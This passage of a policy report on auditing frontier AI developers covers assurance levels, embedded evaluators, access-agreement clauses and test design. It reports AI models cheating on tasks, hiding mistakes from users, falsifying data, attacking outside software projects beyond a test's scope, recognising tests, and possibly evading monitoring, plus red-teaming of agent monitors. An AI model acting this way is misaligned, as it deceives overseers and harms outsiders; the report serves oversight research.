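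Training records include the training data, the rewards the model received, logs of computing use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Assessors can use them to check whether training rewarded cheating and to look for behaviour that a test of the finished model would probably miss. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had left instructions during its training for later versions of itself to hide mistakes from users, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news report. But assessors can't draw conclusions about one training run from the records of another, and a sample that the developer picked may not be typical.

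Staff and internal documents are the main evidence about the company itself, such as who can stop a release and whether anyone has done so. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later review of Anthropic's work on automated research, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Employees can tell an assessor about things she didn't think to ask. They can also be wrong or repeat an official procedure that nobody follows, and interviews cannot establish what a model can do.

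### The four AI Assurance Levels

Most audits combine several of these kinds of access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and his co-authors sort the combinations into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A high level means that readers can be more confident in the auditor's conclusion, whether the auditor finds the company safe or dangerous.

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust | Confidence gained |
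|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one model, with reasoning text and with filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states, including that practice matches its documents | The audited system has no glaring problems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training logs and data; computing records; records of decisions; interviews across several departments | Months at least | That unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company does what it claims in the areas examined; the auditor would notice carelessness and cherry-picked results |
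| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; full computing accounts; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any decision | Several years | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | The auditor would detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout the infrastructure; weights and deployed systems; inspections and interviews at short notice | Continuous | That nobody has a completely new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | The auditor would detect deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

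The paper recommends AAL-1 now for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. The best existing practice had reached AAL-1 when the paper appeared, and the paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at that level. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026. With enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates are very uncertain.

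AAL-4 would resemble arms control more than accounting. Several unconnected audit teams would check one another's work. Inspectors would arrive unannounced and destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and whistleblowers would earn rewards for reporting unrecorded chips. The audited company's government would probably have to take part, because some of the information would be secret and the findings would need enforcement.

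The recommended levels are too low for a government that is buying time. An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can't detect an undisclosed training run, and so can't establish that a developer has no model above the capability ceiling. That takes AAL-3, and convincing a suspicious foreign government would probably take AAL-4. Until those levels exist, an honest auditor would report that it tested the models the developer disclosed and took the developer's word that there were no others. The government would then need separate evidence about the chips.

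Cost is a weak reason to settle for a lower-level audit. The paper loosely estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Even if AAL-3 cost ten times the estimate, a frontier developer could afford it. The harder problems are technical readiness, the shortage of auditors, and developers' willingness to give them access.

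### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer, with access close to that of its staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to employees. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported that Anthropic's leaders compare these evaluators to the examiners who work full-time inside banks.

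In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this with "employee-like access". Later that month, the large American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. All of these promises are voluntary.

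The companies then had to agree on contracts. As late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also creating three tiers for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow subject and need approval to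 publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can demand redactions. METR is in the top tier, which has employee-like access and publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four assessors. The arrangements announced by then were:

| Assessor | Developer | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
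| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) | Anthropic | Model evaluations, alignment and safeguards | Access and reporting still unsettled in October |
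| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the developer | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI can withhold information |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
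| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour.)

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised. Its level of access looks like AAL-2, which is above the best practice of a year earlier. The limits on METR's access to model architecture matter more than they may seem to, because architecture is direct evidence of whether a model thinks in neuralese rather than readable English. Without that evidence, METR may have to rely on Anthropic's word or on indirect tests.

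OpenAI's program is useful but falls well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the published terms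 support the article's main complaint, that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors can examine.

Another concern is Faculty's business ties to Anthropic. Anthropic pays Faculty directly and already runs a joint business group with Faculty's parent, Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. By that standard, a government shouldn't count Faculty's work as an independent check, though Faculty could still be a useful contractor.

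Even a short stay inside a company can reveal faults that nobody could find from outside. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI. METR reported that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Customers never see these monitoring systems, so testing the public product would not have been enough.

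### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic argues that some of the information assessors need could help malicious people, and that some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor. The Indian Express reported two precautions under discussion: having the developer's employees watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at once.

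Attackers also target assessors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for models that were already public, and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A more serious breach could damage the slowdown, since a project that stole a frontier model's weights would skip years of work.

Much of this risk depends on where the work happens. If the assessor works on the developer's premises and hardware, the weights never leave, so an attacker who breaks into the assessor's network won't find a copy there. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they pay to attack their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests similar rules, such as showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

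The paper also suggests having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. Using its output as the main source of evidence looks risky. Ryan Greenblatt, one of three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood, had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes his complaint that their outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An AI summary could help an assessor decide which records to request, but she should read the important ones herself.

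Even when an assessor views confidential information in a secure room, the assessor and the developer may disagree about what can be published, because the fact that best explains why a model is dangerous may also be a valuable trade secret. Publishing nearly all frontier research would prevent many of these disputes, but a government can't count on that. It can instead require a full report for officials with security clearance and a redacted one for the public, so that the people who decide about the ceiling see all the evidence and competitors learn little.

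### An access agreement, clause by clause

A government could start from the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings for scope, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The government could write standard terms under the same headings and make them a condition of training frontier models. The deadlines suggested below are illustrative.

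#### Scope

The scope clause should start from the question the assessor has to answer, because a list of files or models quickly goes out of date. For a slowdown, it might cover "everything reasonably needed to determine whether any model, including one used only by staff, exceeds the ceiling". In its work at OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run, which is a good term. But the first phase covers only that run, and OpenAI admits that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. A better clause would let the assessor follow evidence from one run into another.

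#### Secure rooms

The developer provides a room, computers and enough computing capacity for tests, and logs which files the assessor opens. No weights or training data leave the building. The assessor needs protection too, because a company that owns the computers could read her notes and see her tests in advance. The agreement should give her encrypted storage that the developer can't open, and forbid the developer to train models on her tests. An employee can reasonably watch her handle sensitive files, but should leave the room during interviews.

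#### Who may see what

The assessor should name each person who gets access and state what they may see. METR's system, described in METR (2026), is a good example to follow. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its outputs, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR also checks the backgrounds of new staff, keeps a log of slips and near-misses, and trains people by asking them awkward questions. A ban on working for two developers at once should apply to individuals. If it applied to whole organizations, METR couldn't work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a government would soon run out of qualified assessors.

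The same clause has to protect employees who talk to the assessor. At OpenAI, if someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantial. An employee who wants to report a manager is unlikely to use that route. By October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this and said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A government should give every employee a confidential channel to the assessor and make retaliation illegal.

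#### Time limits

The agreement limits how long the assessor stays. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or 18 person-days. Apollo's six people will have four months at OpenAI, or roughly 500 person-days. The agreement also needs deadlines for the developer, since a company can use up a short visit by answering slowly. The developer might have five working days to hand over a record or object, and ten to request redactions from a draft report. If it misses a deadline, its objection lapses. When a report describes a security fault, the assessor can withhold the technical details until the developer has fixed it, but only up to a set date.

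#### The right to publish

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best now in use. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are weaker. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

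If a contract defines confidential information vaguely, a developer can use its right to protect secrets to veto what an evaluator publishes. One contract that Reuters saw bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. In 2025 OpenAI asked METR to delete a comparison between a published OpenAI paper and an earlier draft, because it regards the contents of drafts as confidential. METR (2025) reported that its conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice. METR also disclosed that the public report on its later pilot with four developers omitted some supporting details without marking the omissions. The agreement should list the permitted grounds for redaction, and the published report should mark each redaction and state the ground for it.

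#### When the developer refuses a request

Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information when sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. Apollo then lists the questions it couldn't assess. Under a voluntary system, a developer can also refuse access to a model altogether, as Anthropic did in September 2026 (eWeek, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

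If a developer refuses to give an assessor the records of a training run, saying they would reveal a valuable method, the government can do more than publish the refusal. It could require the developer to put its reason in writing within five days. A government referee with security clearance would then read the records and decide whether they are relevant to the audit, which also protects the developer from an assessor who asks for secrets out of curiosity. If the records are relevant, the developer can show them under tighter conditions, perhaps to two named people in a room without a network connection. If it still refuses, the government should treat the model as above the ceiling until the developer proves otherwise. Without that rule, a developer whose model is above the ceiling would be better off withholding the records.

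## Auditing a single model

With access to a model, an assessor still has to turn a broad worry about it into a question she can answer with a test. She starts from a harm and works towards a written finding. She should make most of her decisions before she sees any results, because afterwards everyone involved will know which answer each choice produces.

### The harm, the ability and the threshold

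The assessor first names a specific harm, such as "the model, working alone, takes over the network of a well-defended company", because "cyber risk" is too broad to test. She then asks what the model would need to cause that harm. Sometimes it needs an ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software, which is dangerous because a criminal could use it. She tests for this by getting the model to perform as well as it can. Sometimes the harm depends on a tendency, such as attacking systems that nobody asked it to attack, which is dangerous even when every user means well. In that case, she gives the model an ordinary task and watches what it does.

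When METR audited GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model, it first named the dangers that the model might automate AI research and that it might copy itself and survive outside human control. It then estimated how long a software task the model could handle, and concluded that the risk from both dangers was low. A reader who disagrees can tell whether they dispute the dangers, the measurement or the inference from the measurement to the risk.

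Next, the assessor puts the threshold in writing. OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities include a "Critical" level for hacking. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. People could argue for months over what "many" and "well-protected" mean, so an assessor working for a government would add numbers. For example, a model might meet the threshold if it takes control of a specified network in at least one out of ten attempts, with $1,000 of computing per attempt.

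She also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, and tightened security. A few weeks later, after further tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have kept the weaker controls during those weeks. A capability ceiling should likewise treat a model as above the ceiling until tests rule that out. This rule will hold back some harmless models, but it gives developers a reason to pay for better tests.

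### Building or borrowing a test

Existing tests are cheap and make models easy to compare. But the questions may have appeared in a model's training data, and the developer may have tuned the model to do well on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors choose their own measures and criteria, and protect them against gaming, rather than checking only those the developer selected.

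Good new tests take a long time to build. The UK's AISI has 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A US security company helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in.

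A test can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes frontier developers, gives examples in a report on outside testing. Questions about dangerous germs may measure general knowledge of microbiology more than the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking exercise may mostly measure skill at puzzles. A test can also be so easy that it gives no warning, or so hard that a dangerous model fails it.

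AISI published its results for Zero Energy in December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to complete. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. AISI had predicted beforehand that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, which makes it harder to argue now that the range was too easy.

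But AISI also discovered that a misconfigured router in its set-up had let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. So the test measured what an intruder can do after getting a foothold, not whether the models could break in from outside. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real company, such as the lack of a security team to notice the attack and respond. The result therefore covers only part of the harm named above, by showing that the models can take over a small, hardened network from the inside if nobody is watching. AISI plans to test separate starting points inside and outside the network.

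### Getting the model's best effort

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. The assessor switches off the safeguards, gives the model good tools and lets it try many times. If it still refuses some tasks, she can count those refusals as successes and report the result as a cautious upper estimate.

AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable a model appeared, how difficult a task it could solve, and even how fast AI seemed to be progressing. On Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes as failures.

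AISI thinks both models can probably do more than it measured. Better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model might improve the results. An assessor can't try everything, but she can keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. If she runs out of money first, she should report that the score was still rising.

### Comparing the model with skilled people

An official can learn very little from a score of 60 percent on a set of coding tasks. It helps to know how long the tasks take a skilled person. METR gives models more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Models succeed less often as the tasks get longer. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's 50 percent time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test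 Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon refers to human working time, not how long the model runs.

To assess whether a model would help a criminal, an assessor needs to give the same task to people with and without the model and compare how far they get. AISI did not make this comparison in Zero Energy.

Even a well-designed comparison can depend on one judgement call. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had previously tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate of the model's horizon changed enormously with the treatment of those attempts:

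| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure in effect assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts lost information about several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, because the model had cheated on them. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

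Suppose a government had set its ceiling at a horizon of 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the ceiling by the first estimate and above it by the other two. But the interval around the first estimate, which uses METR's standard method, extends to 40 hours, so it doesn't rule out that the model is above the ceiling. If the developer has to prove that the model is below the ceiling, none of the three methods provides that proof.

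METR handled this well by applying its standard rule and publishing the alternatives. The next step for a government assessor would be to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, since a cheating attempt is little evidence of whether the model could have done the task honestly. She should plan time for this, because in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its own hacking evaluations.

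METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. This seems reasonable for a single release, but it would be weak support for a decision about a ceiling. Some of the scores came from the company under audit, and the trend is least reliable for judging a model that departs from it, which is the kind a government most needs to catch.

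### Rare failures

Assessors who test a model's tendencies often want to show that a behavior almost never happens, which takes far more test runs than most people expect.

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

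When *p* is small, the left side is close to *e*^(−*np*), so *np* is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). The upper bound is therefore about 3/*n*.

After 300 clean runs, the model may still fail up to 1 percent of the time. If people use it a million times, it could fail 10,000 times. To lower that limit to 1 in 100,000, the assessor needs about 300,000 clean runs. Those runs would cost about $50 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

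Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated research task, and OpenAI's system card summarises the results. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. Allowing for chance, the true rate in that task is probably between 0.10 and 0.27 percent. With only 300 runs, Apollo would have had a 60 percent chance of seeing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained what harm bad data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the formula, the true rate under those instructions could still be as high as 0.015 percent, or 150 in a million.

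The formula gives too low a bound on the failure rate if the runs aren't independent. Suppose an assessor writes 100 scenarios, runs each one five times and sees no failure. With 500 independent runs, the bound would be 3/500, or 0.6 percent. But if failure depends mainly on the scenario, the repeats add little information, and the correct bound is closer to 3/100, or 3 percent. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles.

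The test situations also have to resemble real use. An assessor can choose unusually difficult situations to make failures common enough to study, but then she can't present the result as a failure rate for ordinary users. An attacker, however, will look for those situations, so for misuse the worst case may be more relevant than the average.

### The UK government's test of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and claimed that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within what users had authorised. For part of its evidence, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool, and had each model redo the last step in a simulated workspace. An AI monitor then checked for bad behaviour and raised 34 high-severity flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. High severity meant behaviour that a reasonable user would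 probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

That difference is too large to be due to chance, and the test is unusually similar to ordinary work. But even the better rate works out to about 630 serious flags per million tasks.

AISI tested a much less ordinary kind of situation, in which AI agents had recently caused trouble. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each run five times. The model had to solve a difficult hacking exercise after earlier attempts had failed, and it seemed to have internet access that someone had left on by accident. Other AI systems simulated everything the model touched, so it could do no real damage. The researchers switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

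AISI tested whether the models would leave the exercise and attack outsiders. In 29 percent of runs, Astra reached the most serious stage, in which it tried to insert harmful code into an open-source software project outside the limits of the exercise. It had typically reasoned that, because the target seemed to use the project's software, harmful code there would let it solve the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol reached this stage in 6 percent of runs. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

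The researchers then took the ten scenarios that had most often provoked this behaviour and added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. This reduced the number of runs in which Astra attacked outsiders from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. With so few runs, the remaining rate in those ten scenarios could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 percent.

AISI's test found an important exception to OpenAI's account. Astra behaved better than its predecessor in everyday coding but worse in difficult security work after repeated failure. OpenAI's replayed tasks couldn't show the worse behavior, because few of the employees' tasks would have looked like AISI's scenarios. An official who had read only about OpenAI's simulation might have approved Astra for the kind of work in which it was most likely to misbehave.

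To its credit, OpenAI included a summary of AISI's results in the system card. The figures there are lower than those in AISI's own report, at 60 cases in 499 runs, falling to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet. They apparently come from an earlier round of testing, and AISI made the simulation more realistic before it published its report, so the difference is not evidence that the model changed.

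The 29 percent reflects what Astra tends to do when OpenAI's filters fail or are absent, which a government needs to know before it decides how much to rely on them. It does not estimate how often Astra attacks strangers in real use, because AISI designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour and the filters would probably have blocked much of it. Souly and colleagues conclude that developers increasingly need defences besides alignment, such as monitoring and isolated test environments.

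AISI built its test from known incidents, so the test was also likely to find only failures similar to known ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) quotes the institute's view that spotting new kinds of failure remains "an urgent and open technical question".

### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. When Apollo ran Astra at its highest effort setting, this happened in 51 percent of samples. At the next setting down, it happened in 41 percent, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's rate was 9.6 percent, but it was below 1 percent in the original work. These figures include only the suspicions that models wrote down, so the true rates may be higher.

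A made-up example shows how much a model's ability to recognize tests can weaken a clean result. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden fault that makes it misbehave in 1 percent of the situations it believes are real. She runs 300 tests and sees no misbehavior.

- If a faulty model never recognises a test, it has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 runs without misbehaving. Her estimate that the model is faulty drops from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent.
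- If a faulty model recognises nine tests out of ten, its chance of a clean result is 74 percent. Her estimate drops only to 7.6 percent.
- If it recognises every test, her estimate stays at 10 percent, however many runs she does.

She usually doesn't know which of these cases she is in. Apollo had only three days with Astra and saw high rates of test recognition, so it rightly said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

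A model's ability to recognize tests also makes bad results harder to interpret. AISI thinks Astra may have carried out some of its attacks because it had noticed that the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the finding is much less alarming. But a model that mistakes real systems for simulated ones is dangerous even if it would never knowingly hurt anyone. AISI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly concluded that parts of their environment were simulated, and then attacked real systems.

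An assessor can still learn a good deal. Although a model can hide an ability, it can't fake one it lacks without cheating, which a careful reader of the records might notice. The Zero Energy results are therefore valid whether or not the models knew they were in a simulation.

Another argument for safety is that a model is unable to cause harm. If it can't do something even when it tries, its intentions matter much less. METR focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities for this reason. The argument depends on testing that draws out the model's full ability, and it stops working for each harm once a model can cause it, as has apparently already happened with hacking.

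Behavioural tests are more useful if the assessor measures how realistic they are. OpenAI showed an AI judge pairs of records, one original and one replayed with Astra, and asked which was real. The judge chose the replayed one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI also repeated its comparison of the two models after removing the tasks in which either had mentioned a test, and Astra still had 57 percent fewer high-severity flags. This is reassuring about the comparison, but it doesn't rule out that a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

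The best additional evidence comes from sources such as records of the model's training and its everyday work inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and reported misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. I put little weight on that, since catching clumsy misbehaviour doesn't show that anyone would catch careful concealment. METR would worry if later models suddenly showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring. It thinks no traditional test before release can settle this, and that assessors need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

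### How outside tests fit with the developer's own

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the industry's position that outside tests "complement – but do not replace" internal ones. The developer's staff know the system best, while outsiders bring independence, special expertise and a fresh view. According to the report, outsiders can repeat a developer's tests, check its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply skills the developer lacks, for example in biology. Repeating a test is most useful when the result is surprising or puts the model just below a threshold.

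The Forum is right that outsiders can't take over all the testing. Without OpenAI's records, nobody outside the company could have replayed 54,000 internal tasks, and three days is far too short to study a model thoroughly. A developer also has to test its model throughout training, long before an outside assessor has a finished test to run.

But AISI's experience suggests that the choice of outside test matters a great deal. If AISI had repeated OpenAI's simulation, it would probably have confirmed that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found the exception because it used its own method. A government with enough money for only one kind of outside test should usually prefer a new method to repeating the developer's, except when a model is close to the ceiling and a small error in the developer's score could change the decision.

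The Forum also describes developers deciding when to involve assessors and how deeply. This suits voluntary testing, but a government that enforces a ceiling can't accept it, because a developer could invite the assessors late or ask them to examine only the risks on which it expects to pass. The government should set the timing and let the assessor choose the methods.

### Writing the finding

The finding should be narrow enough that another team could try to prove it wrong. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Zero Energy, it might read:

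> With its safeguards off, the tested version took administrative control of the research part of a small, hardened network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. It started with access to internal systems but no passwords, and no security team was watching. This exceeds the threshold of one success in ten attempts for attacks that begin inside a network. We did not measure whether the model could get in from outside, or how much it would help a human attacker. More computing power or better tools might make it faster or cheaper.

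This threshold is the illustrative one from earlier, narrowed to fit what the test measured. Ideally, the assessor would have written separate thresholds for attacks from inside and outside before the first run. Changing a threshold's wording afterwards is acceptable only if the assessor explains why in the finding.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each finding also state the conditions it depends on, and lapse automatically when they change. A finding that a model is below the ceiling should lapse when the developer trains the model further, gives it better tools or greatly increases the computing power it can use for each task. The assessor also has to find out about any such change, even to a version that only the developer's staff use.

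## Assessing the risk inside a company

A developer's staff may use a new model for months before customers can, and some models never go on sale. In early November 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training them between July and October, and that employees using the best one thought it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the true figure may be far lower, but the models were clearly doing a lot of the company's work.

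A test timed to a model's public release comes too late if the company already uses the model internally, and it never happens if the company doesn't release the model. By the time of release, the model's agents (copies of it that carry out long tasks on a computer) may have spent months writing code for the next model, often with all the permissions of the employee who started them.

Testing the model earlier would solve only part of the problem. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) points out that model tests cover what a model can do and how it tends to behave, but not whether the company's set-up would let it do harm. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to model weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta. Testing the four companies' models would not reveal this difference.

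An assessment of the whole company covers every model its staff use, what the agents may do without approval, who or what monitors them, what has already gone wrong, and how soon a more capable model will arrive. It happens on a schedule, so a developer can't avoid it by delaying a release. METR (2025) planned to assess each developer this way at regular intervals and combine the results into a public report on the industry. Release tests are still necessary because customers will try things that employees wouldn't.

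### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the pilot mentioned earlier, was the first attempt at this. It is the best procedure for a government to start from, and it went as follows:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part. The assessment covered the period from February 16 to March 16, 2026.
2. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning.
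3. Each company answered a questionnaire about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving.
4. METR wrote a private report for each company.
5. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish.
6. METR wrote a public report on all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication, made minor corrections and additions in response to comments, and published on May 19.

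The companies had a right to approve facts about themselves in step 5, but not the public report. They could object to METR's reasoning but couldn't stop METR from publishing it. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

The public report came out nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and a developer can train a new model in less time than that. A government could get the findings sooner by having the assessor send the private reports to cleared officials and the companies at the same time.

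### Means, motive and opportunity

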